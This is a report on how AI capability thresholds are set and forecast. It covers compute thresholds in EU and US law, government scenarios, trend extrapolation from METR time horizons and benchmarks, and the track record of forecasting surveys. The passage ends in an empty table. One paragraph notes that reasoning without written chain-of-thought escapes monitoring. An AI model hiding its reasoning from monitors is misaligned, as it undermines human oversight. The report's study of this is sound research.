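The threshold of 10^25 operations will probably have to change, because the Act defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models, and a fixed number cannot keep up with them. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter made this point in a statement in the *AI Act Documents*. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under these duties. As computing gets cheaper, the rules will cover more companies than the chairs intended, because more will train models above the threshold, including models well behind the most advanced ones.

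The compute threshold also misses models that become dangerous below it, which is the more worrying mistake. More efficient training is one way this can happen. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. A model that needs 3 × 10^25 operations today, three times the EU's threshold, would need 10^25 next year and about 3.3 × 10^24 the year after, when it would be clearly exempt despite having the same abilities.

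Something like this had already happened before the Code was finished. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model, which has 37 billion parameters active at a time, on 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of words). The usual rule of thumb, six operations per active parameter per token, puts the training at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests. Whether the threshold covered every frontier model in mid-2025 therefore depends on whether R1 counts as one.

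The statutory thresholds count only the computation used in training, but reasoning models also use a lot each time someone runs them. A user who pays for more reasoning can get better results from the same model without changing its legal status. Samwald and colleagues included run-time compute among the things a company should consider in its assessments, and suggested it as one possible trigger for further tests. But a company has to do these assessments only for models the rules already cover, and training compute largely determines which models those are.

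Developers can also pass a large model's abilities to a small one by training it on the large model's answers, which takes far less computation than developing the same skills from scratch. Or they can specialise a small model in a narrow field. Unlike METR's template for smaller companies, a threshold based on compute alone has no exception for specialised models.

Compute is therefore better suited to deciding which companies must test their models, which is roughly how the EU and California use it. A company that crosses the compute threshold must assess its model and report on it, but may still release it. A threshold that is too low creates extra paperwork for some harmless models, while one that is too high may let a dangerous model reach the public without anyone having been legally required to assess it.

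Both jurisdictions can revise their thresholds, but the EU can do so faster. The European Commission can change the EU threshold without new legislation, and can designate a model below it on other grounds, such as benchmark results or the number of business users. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature has to act on them. The EU's power to designate individual models is the more useful safeguard against small, capable models, if officials notice them.

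Other proposals would rely more on capability from the start. The European Commission's in-house research service, the JRC, has proposed combining capability triggers with safety benchmarks, though it describes the current benchmarks as still in development. It would keep the most rigorous and expensive evaluations for a subset of models. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that US legislation define covered models by capability, together with the developer's revenue and spending. A capability trigger reduces the need to predict how compute relates to danger, but someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law applies to it.

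### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic, which endorsed the law, describes this as its main requirement. A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

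A covered company must describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose such a risk, and how it applies safeguards based on the results. The state does not choose the thresholds, and the company does not have to estimate when its models will reach them. It must review its framework at least once a year, but the review does not have to include predictions about the year ahead.

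Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law, including the threshold of 10^26 operations. It takes effect in January 2027. Like California's law, it requires large developers to publish how they handle severe risks but does not require a forecast. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours in New York and, in most cases, within 15 days in California. These deadlines apply only after an incident, so they don't depend on accurate forecasts.

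The origins of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act help explain why neither requires forecasts. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe company frameworks as a foundation for both laws and for the EU's rules. Both states kept the practice of letting companies write their own thresholds but, unlike the European drafters, did not add a dated estimate.

SB 53 makes existing promises firmer. In Anthropic's view, the law ensures that companies can't quietly abandon their transparency practices when competition intensifies. Companies can still change their frameworks if they publish the new version and their reasons. But the state can penalise a company for failing to follow its own framework, which gives lawyers a reason to keep it modest. A company that volunteers detailed predictions and promises to act on them takes on a legal risk that vaguer competitors avoid.

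Companies must send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Williams and Freund consider the contents of these summaries broadly consistent with Anthropic's Risk Reports. An official who reads several summaries in a row might see a model family getting closer to a threshold, and could make a forecast that the law does not require the company to make.

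OpenAI uses one public document for both California and the EU, so it could satisfy the stricter rule for readers in both places. A later version of METR's template (2025) makes this easier by marking which clauses come from the Code and which from SB 53. A company that already has to prepare a dated estimate for the EU could publish it in California with little extra work, although it might prefer not to reveal it to competitors.

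### Government trend reports and scenarios

Most published government documents avoid giving dates for future AI capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested leading models since November 2023 and published its first public account of the results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. The report covers areas such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and autonomous behaviour. According to the Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the aim is a clear picture of what the systems "can and cannot currently do". The Institute can be fairly confident about current capabilities because it ran the tests, but readers who extend the trends into 2027 must add their own assumptions.

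The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) looks further ahead in *AI Scenarios 2030*, which it developed with the Institute, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and outside experts. It describes five possible futures. They range from one in which AI progress slows and causes less disruption than people expected to one in which it takes off and drives major economic change, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026).

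GO-Science calls these scenarios "not predictions" and says the real future may mix elements of all five. It wants departments to use them as a shared starting point and to stress-test their policies by asking how each would fare in every scenario. For example, a plan to train more cybersecurity inspectors by 2029 might be ample if AI progress slows but far too late if it speeds up. The exercise can expose a plan that works in only one scenario, but it does not commit a department to a budget or a deadline. Officials still have to decide how much to spend preparing for a scenario that may not happen.

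GO-Science considers it clear that AI will have a profound impact by 2030, and all of its scenarios share this forecast. It is reasonable that GO-Science is much more confident about this than about how the impact will happen, but the forecast is too broad to help a department decide what to build first.

The new scenarios replace five from the UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, which also looked ahead to 2030 and was presented as "not a statement of government policy". GO-Science updated them because capabilities, investment and geopolitics had changed so much since 2023. Scenarios can go out of date well before the year they describe, even if none has been proved wrong.

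The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has taken a similar approach. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) presents four scenarios as plausible, ranging from stalled to accelerated progress, based on expert views and a trial version of the OECD's indicators of AI capability. The paper carries a notice that it does not represent the official views of the OECD or its member countries, so no government has adopted it as a plan.

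It has still had some influence. The OECD describes it as a contribution to the International AI Safety Report 2026, an evidence review by a large international group of experts. That report also treats a slowdown, steady progress and a sharp acceleration by 2030 as plausible. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, also helped draft the EU Code. Asking companies for dates is compatible with offering governments scenarios, since a company knows its own training plans and a government has to prepare for every company's.

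The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) warns that the most powerful systems may pose new national security risks in the near future, and gives the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing centre, the job of evaluating them. The plan does not depend on a date or a set of scenarios. Officials learn about a danger when a model shows it, and how much warning they get depends on how early they can test.

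### One expected date or several futures

A planner who schedules around a single date will tend to forget how uncertain that date is. Suppose a company fills in METR's template with a 10 percent chance of reaching the next tier within 6 months, 50 percent within 18 months and 90 percent within four years, and the necessary safeguard takes 12 months to build. A manager who remembers only the middle figure would think the company had six months to spare. If the company waits six months to start, there is a 50 percent chance that the dangerous model arrives before the safeguard is ready. If it starts immediately, the chance is still about 30 percent, assuming that the probability rises steadily between the 6-month and 18-month points. The company would need some other protection in case the model arrives first, such as a limit on further training.

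Scenarios make the early case harder to forget because they name it and put it in writing. But a "plausible" scenario could have a 5 percent chance or a 50 percent chance, and a finance ministry asked to pay for protection against the fastest scenario would want to know which. Without a probability, the ministry may well prepare only for the middle scenario and so return to planning for one expected future.

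Officials can reduce this problem by tying money or legal powers to something they can observe. For example, a department might agree in advance to make extra funds available to hospitals and power companies the same month if the AI Security Institute finds that a model can carry out a specified attack on a defended network. The department would still have to judge whether a few months' warning is enough to spend the money well.

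## Extrapolating trends: how threshold dates are calculated

A company that gives the EU a date for its next risk tier usually calculates it by extending a trend. Its staff choose a measure of ability, plot the best models' results against their release dates, and fit a line or curve. They then decide which result corresponds to the written threshold, read off when the line or curve reaches that result, and subtract the lead time for the safeguard.

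If the measure grows by doubling, the main calculation fits on one line:

months to threshold = doubling time × log2(threshold level ÷ current level)

All three inputs to the calculation are uncertain. The doubling time is estimated from past models and may change. The current level comes from noisy tests of the newest model. The threshold level is mostly a guess, because frameworks describe dangerous abilities in words and nobody has established what score would match those descriptions.

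### From training compute to a test score

METR's template for smaller developers starts from training compute instead of the calendar. This takes two steps. Developers first measure how badly a model guesses the next fragment of a text, which they call its loss. Loss falls along a power law as compute grows:

loss = E + A ÷ C^b

Here C is training compute, E is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and A and b are constants that developers estimate from smaller models. If b were 0.05, ten times the compute would reduce the removable part of the loss by about 11 percent. This relationship has been regular enough for developers to plan very expensive training runs around it.

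Nobody writes a safety threshold in terms of loss, so the second step converts loss into a score on some task, usually with an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(M − loss)))

M is the loss at which a model gets half the tasks right, and k sets how steep the curve is. Scores stay near zero while loss is high, climb quickly as loss falls, then flatten out near 100 percent.

Both steps can introduce errors. To predict a future model's loss, a forecaster has to know how much compute it will use and assume that algorithms don't improve. The relationship between loss and score can shift when developers train a model further after its main run, as *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes.

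Forecasts made from the flat start of the S-curve are also unreliable. Suppose three successive generations of models score 1, 2 and 4 percent on a hacking test, so the odds of success roughly double each generation. If that rate continues, models will reach 50 percent between four and five generations later. If the odds are actually tripling, models will take fewer than three generations. On a test with 100 tasks, those scores mean one, two and four successes, which are too few to tell doubling from tripling.

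Benchmark scores are also harder to predict than loss because the steps used to calculate them weaken their correlation with compute. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They measured the probability that a model gave the right answer out of everything it could have written. On a benchmark of science questions, this probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90 percent of questions. When they considered only the listed answers, that share fell to about 40 percent. Marking each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

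A larger model can assign more probability to the right answer than a smaller one and still get the question wrong, because the probability of a wrong answer can rise even more. For example, if the right answer rises from 2 to 3 percent while a plausible wrong answer rises from 1 to 4 percent, the larger model will favor the wrong answer where the smaller one favored the right one.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) predicts complex abilities from scores on standard benchmarks instead of from compute. The method assumes that a few underlying abilities explain most scores, and that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those abilities. A forecaster can therefore combine results from models that companies trained in very different ways. But the forecaster has to test some models from a new family before predicting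 anything about the rest, so the method gives little warning about a family that doesn't exist yet.

### Tests on models outside the fitted data

A curve can fit past models well and still predict new ones badly, so useful studies test forecasts on results withheld from the forecaster. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) compares S-shaped curves with a neural network trained to extend the accuracy records of openly available models. Across 66 tasks, the S-curves' predictions were off by 3.56 percentage points on average, and the network's by 1.99. Accuracy rose steadily with scale on some tasks, stopped improving on others, and fell on a few, and no single family of curves can describe all of these patterns. These errors are small, but the network was given the earlier part of each accuracy record, which a company doesn't have when it makes predictions about a model it has not begun to train.

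In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues ran a test closer to what a safety framework needs. They sorted 38 models into four groups by release date. They fitted their methods to the earliest group and predicted the next, then added that group to the data and repeated the process. They counted errors only for models that set a record when they were released.

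They compared six methods. Two predicted a benchmark score directly from training compute or release date. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability and then converted it into a score. That measure was either the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, or the single number that best summarises a model's results across many benchmarks. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points.

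| Intermediate measure | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Summary of benchmark scores | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date was a better predictor than compute in both two-step comparisons, probably because it also reflects better algorithms. Pimpale and colleagues had few record-setting models to work with, so small differences between the methods may not be meaningful.

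How much an eight-point error matters depends on where the threshold is. Suppose scores take a year to climb from 20 to 80 percent along an S-curve. Around the middle of the curve, eight points is about six weeks of progress. Between 2 and 10 percent, where a cautious developer might set an early warning threshold, eight points is more than seven months.

The effort people put into using a model can matter more than the choice of method. With simple tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. The best public system using the same model solved 62 percent. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made two forecasts for January 2026, 54 percent with simple tools and 87 percent with the best ones. For Cybench, a hacking test, they forecast 55 and 66 percent. They warned that these figures might be too low because their method did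 not account for models that spend more computation on each answer.

### The time horizon

Benchmarks have a maximum score, and once models reach it, the trend line can't rise any further. In 2025, METR introduced a measure with no fixed maximum in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). The paper uses 170 tasks, ranging from recognising a type of file, which takes a person about three seconds, to speeding up a financial program, which takes eight hours. METR timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, and its staff estimated the times for the rest. Each model then tried each task about eight times.

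Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, so Kwa and colleagues fitted an S-curve for each model:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and σ is the function 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)). The fitting procedure finds h and β for each model. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50 percent, so h is the model's 50 percent time horizon. β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

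By this measure, GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019, and OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes in 2025. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Extending this trend, they calculated that models would reach a horizon of 167 hours, or one working month, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

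A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the model can work unattended. A model with that horizon can still fail at some two-hour tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

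Estimates of any single model's horizon are imprecise. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but at only about seven when it excluded publicly available tasks. METR's statistician also replaced the model's occasional failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. The estimate dropped from 12 hours to nine, even though the hypothetical model was strictly better. Unexpected failures on easy tasks make the fitted S-curve shallower, which lengthens the estimated horizon.

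The doubling time is more reliable, because most of these errors affect all models alike. If METR chose tasks that suit AI, every model's horizon would be too long, but the trend line would be no steeper. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but change the doubling time by less than 10 percent. One possible error would affect the slope. If more skilled professionals did the harder tasks, METR would have underestimated the length of those tasks. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

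A doubling of the time horizon may also represent more progress at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed this range between GPT-4 and early 2025, so some of the growth in that period probably overstates how much they improved. This can't explain the fast growth since then, which has all been above 30 minutes.

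### The trend speeds up

There were signs of faster growth from the start, since o3 was clearly above the trend line for a seven-month doubling time. By August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024.

In January 2026, METR (2026) released a new version of the measure with 228 tasks, including 31 that take a person at least eight hours. It published doubling times for both sets of tasks.

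| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Growth looks faster in recent years with either set of tasks, but METR's switch to the new set shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth. The new tasks lowered the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated how long the others would take. If those estimated times are consistently too high, growth has accelerated less than it appears.

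The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), produced by the research group Epoch AI, is a useful second measure from outside METR. It combines many benchmark scores into one number. The index estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so a model gets more credit for doing well on a hard test. Epoch set the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, released less than 14 months later, at 150. The index normally gains a similar number of points each year, so forecasters divide the points left to a threshold by the yearly gain to estimate when a model will reach it.

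In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* compared eight kinds of curve on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine learning problems. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch fitted each curve to models from before a cutoff date, scored its predictions for the next six months, and then repeated the test with later cutoffs.

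Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Two straight lines fit those three best, one for ordinary models and one two to three times as steep for reasoning models. The fourth, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a setup developers had not focused on in training, though Epoch also had little early data for it.

This is good evidence against a single straight line since 2023, but weaker evidence about what comes next, because several accelerating curves did nearly as well as the two lines and Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reaches a similar conclusion about the time horizon using a different statistical model.

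Curves that fit the same past data can give dates decades apart for capabilities far beyond today's. METR (2026) gives an example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose model includes an assumption about whether doublings get easier or harder over time. Changing this assumption alone moves the forecast arrival of an AI that can do all of a company's coding from 2028 to 2050.

### METR's November 2026 update

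METR published its next revision on November 20, 2026. The title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is almost twice as fast as the original trend.

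The older tasks had become too easy to measure such models. None took a person more than 30 hours, and METR had warned since May that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. When a model passes nearly every task, its estimated horizon depends on the few it fails. METR added much longer tasks, but calibrating them takes many hours of skilled work. Timing two people on each of 50 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, more than METR used to time its entire original set.

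METR also added work that a computer can't mark automatically, such as designing new AI evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring the arguments. METR did rate newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, when models a year earlier were clearly below it. But Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on such work will remain hard to establish.

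Models improve fastest on tasks that a computer can grade, because developers can train models on them directly. These tasks are also the easiest to put in a benchmark, so a forecaster who extends a benchmark trend may be extrapolating from the tasks on which progress is fastest.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is already very large. He compares time horizons calculated from benchmarks with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as those at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google, and he finds that the gap is growing. If the ratio stayed at 33, real work would trail the benchmarks by about five doublings, or 18 months at the November pace. If it keeps growing, the delay will be longer. His figures depend on converting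 ECI scores into time horizons, which adds uncertainty, and some of the tasks that staff gave the models may have been impossible. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data from Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the key evidence.

This gap matters more for some risks than for others. The fast trend is probably a fair guide for cyberattacks, because a hacker, like a model working on METR's older tasks, quickly gets feedback on whether an attempt worked. It is a poorer guide to AI research, where people need judgement to choose a direction and may wait months to learn whether they chose well.

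### From a 12-hour horizon to a date

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. Suppose a company decided then that a model would be dangerous at 167 hours, the working month that Kwa and colleagues used. The horizon would have to grow about 13.9-fold (167 ÷ 12), or 3.8 doublings. That would take until spring 2028 (27 months) if the horizon doubled every seven months, or until spring 2027 (14 months) if it doubled every 3.6 months. The 2027 date is more than a year before the earliest date in the range that Kwa and colleagues gave, which allowed for uncertainty in the measurements but not for a change in the trend.

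The choice of 167 hours is arbitrary because nobody knows which time horizon matches a written threshold. The table also shows the calculation for a working week and for about three months of work.

| Dangerous level | Doublings from 12 hours | Months at a 7-month doubling time | Months at a 3.6-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 1.7 | 12 | 6 |
| 167 hours | 3.8 | 27 | 14 |
| 500 hours | 5.4 | 38 | 19 |

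Two companies could cite the same METR chart and disagree about when to start building a safeguard that takes 12 months. A company that believes the bottom figure in the slow column can wait more than two years, while one that believes the top figure in the fast column is already six months late.

When progress is faster, the choice of level changes the threshold date by fewer months. Going from 40 to 500 hours takes about two years at the slower pace and just over one year at the faster pace. This doesn't help the company much, because it also has less time to build the safeguard.

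The threshold date also depends on the starting point, which is uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. At the faster pace, that range alone would put the 167-hour level 5 to 18 months away.

Trend lines are safer for thresholds only a few doublings away, because the shape of the curve matters less at that distance. If each doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before, starting at 3.6 months, models would reach 167 hours in about 12 months rather than 14. The difference is much larger for very distant levels, because on such a curve any number of further doublings would take less than three years.

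The company also has to choose a success rate. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80 percent success were four to six times shorter than at 50 percent, so requiring 80 percent would make the threshold date seven to nine months later at the faster pace. An 80 percent rate may be right for a model that has to run research projects without help. But an attacker who can try many times without getting caught may need only one success in five, and the 50 percent horizon would then give a date that is too late.

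Some thresholds are hard to express in hours. Anthropic's threshold for AI research, for example, concerns the overall pace of progress. METR says that converting horizons into a research speed-up would require measuring how long people spend instructing models, waiting for them and checking their work. Horizons also differ between fields. METR found them to be 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software, so a threshold for biological weapons would need its own tasks and trend.

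### Scoring the extrapolations

Although many of its inputs are uncertain, a trend forecast makes them explicit and can be scored later, unlike most of the judgements in company policies. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The measure has faults, but there is no obvious replacement.

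The 40-hour row can already be checked. METR published its three doubling times for the new tasks in January 2026, before Opus 4.6 came out. Starting from 12 hours in February, the rate since 2019 gives January 2027 for a 40-hour horizon, the rate since 2023 gives September 2026, and the rate since 2024 gives July 2026. In November, METR reported a horizon of roughly 40 hours for models that included one OpenAI had announced in September. The recent rates were more accurate than the long-run one, although METR had changed its tasks again by then.

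Cotra's own forecast was too low. In January 2026, she extended METR's trend, adjusted upward for the possibility that it had sped up, and predicted a horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year, with a one in five chance that it would exceed 40. Less than two months later, she called her forecasts for software engineering "much too conservative". By November, the best models had horizons of about 40 hours.

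A forecast for a narrower skill was even further off. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers problems that a model solves without writing out its reasoning. This skill matters for safety because it leaves no written reasoning for a monitor to check. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that the time horizon for such problems could exceed seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September 2026, they estimated that Astra's was probably 15 to 40 minutes.

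Forecasts can also overestimate the pace of progress. Greenblatt had thought there were reasonable arguments for an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, as companies greatly expanded training by reward. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a large share of computing budgets. The November figure of 3.6 months shows no slowdown yet.

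## Forecasting surveys and tournaments: how accurate they were

A trend line leaves out much of what people in the field know, such as which skills companies are about to train for. An alternative is to ask people, and the EU's Code of Practice lets companies base their estimates on surveys and pooled forecasts. Several groups have collected dated predictions about AI and compared them with results. On most questions about capabilities, AI progressed faster than forecasters expected.

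### How to score a forecast

Nobody can score a forecast until its question resolves, which means that the event has happened or the deadline has passed, and people can agree on the answer. For yes-or-no questions, the usual measure is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Someone who gives an event a 30 percent chance scores:

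(0.30 − 1)² = 0.49 if the event happens

(0.30 − 0)² = 0.09 if it does not

Lower Brier scores are better, and anyone can get 0.25 by always saying 50 percent. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that superforecasters, who are generalists with a documented record of accurate probability forecasts, had a median score of 0.111 on two rounds of one forecasting benchmark. Scores on different sets of questions are hard to compare, because someone who always says 5 percent can do well on a list made up mostly of unlikely events that don't happen.

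Forecasters are calibrated if the events they call 30 percent likely happen about 30 percent of the time. Checking this takes many questions, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 30 percent ten times will see five or more of the events happen about one time in seven. For quantities such as a test score, forecasters can give a range that they are 80 percent sure contains the answer. If they are calibrated, about 80 percent of those ranges should contain it.

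### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, 38 of which had resolved by mid-2025.

The table shows the probability each group had given to four AI results that later occurred, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

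| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

A forecast of 2.3 percent for something that happens has a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. Experts gave the four results an average probability of 24.6 percent, compared with 9.7 percent from superforecasters. Experts were therefore less wrong, but they still considered each result less likely than not.

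These four questions are about nearly the same thing. If they were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four results. But the same improvements in language models helped with all of them, so a forecaster who didn't foresee those improvements would have been wrong on all four. The superforecasters' record on AI is therefore better described as one large mistake than as four separate ones. The mistake was understandable, since the tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

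Participants underestimated progress in some technologies but overestimated it in others. The median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram among experts and $4.50 among superforecasters, but the actual price was $7.50. Participants also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. Adjusting every forecast toward faster progress to correct for excessive caution would have made these forecasts less accurate.

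On the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. Individual participants in both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but they did not beat the simple rules of always predicting no change or extending the current trend. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, these rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. For AI benchmarks, however, predicting no change would have been very inaccurate.

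Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over the individual participants. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, asked its readers around the start of 2025 to predict the state of AI at the end of the year. It received 421 responses, mostly from people it reached through its newsletter and on X. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

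The respondents were an unusual group. About 73 percent had some professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

The first five rows of the table are benchmarks related to AI research. RE-Bench consists of machine learning research problems, and a score of 1 matches a baseline set by human experts. OSWorld tests simple computer use, and FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. The last column covers the minority of respondents who also gave an 80 percent range.

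| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Share of 80% ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
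| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The median forecast looks very accurate on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, but partly because of luck. The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks that newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have scored higher. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 percent to about 24 percent. The median forecast was about 30 percent below the final result among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 percent above it among those who answered afterwards, so the errors partly offset each other in the overall median.

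Respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. The median respondent forecast that a single model would solve more than 87 percent of the problems, but 87 percent was the total when Epoch counted every problem that any of the models it tested had ever solved. Respondents had good reasons to expect high scores, since they knew that companies were training models specifically for the benchmark and that scores tend to rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the S-curve.

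The error on Cybench matters more because Cybench measures hacking skill. After reading the few dozen explanations that respondents gave, Epoch AI suggests that some never extended the existing trend and that others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny. Extending the trend would not have helped much. Pimpale and colleagues did so, and their forecast for January 2026 was 66 percent with the best tools, only four points above the survey's median. Their forecast for SWE-bench Verified, 87 percent, was also almost the same as the respondents', so asking 421 people added very little to a fitted curve on these two tests.

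The OSWorld forecast was also too low, and the gap widened when Epoch raised the result from 66.3 to 72.6 percent after publishing its analysis. The share of accurate ranges in the OSWorld row may therefore be based on the older figure. OSWorld's maintainers also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so results from before and after the change are not strictly comparable.

Respondents made their worst forecast on revenue. They expected faster progress in AI than almost anyone else, but they predicted only about half of what companies actually earned. AI Digest had given them an outdated starting figure, which explains some of the error. But many of them also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, when it actually grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

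Averaged over the seven questions, 77 percent of the ranges contained the result, close to the intended 80 percent. This is weaker evidence of good calibration than it appears, because the hundreds of ranges were forecasts of only seven results.

### Forecasts of OpenAI's own risk levels

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings during 2025. OpenAI's first framework rated each of four risk categories as low, medium, high or critical.

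| Category | Change in question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
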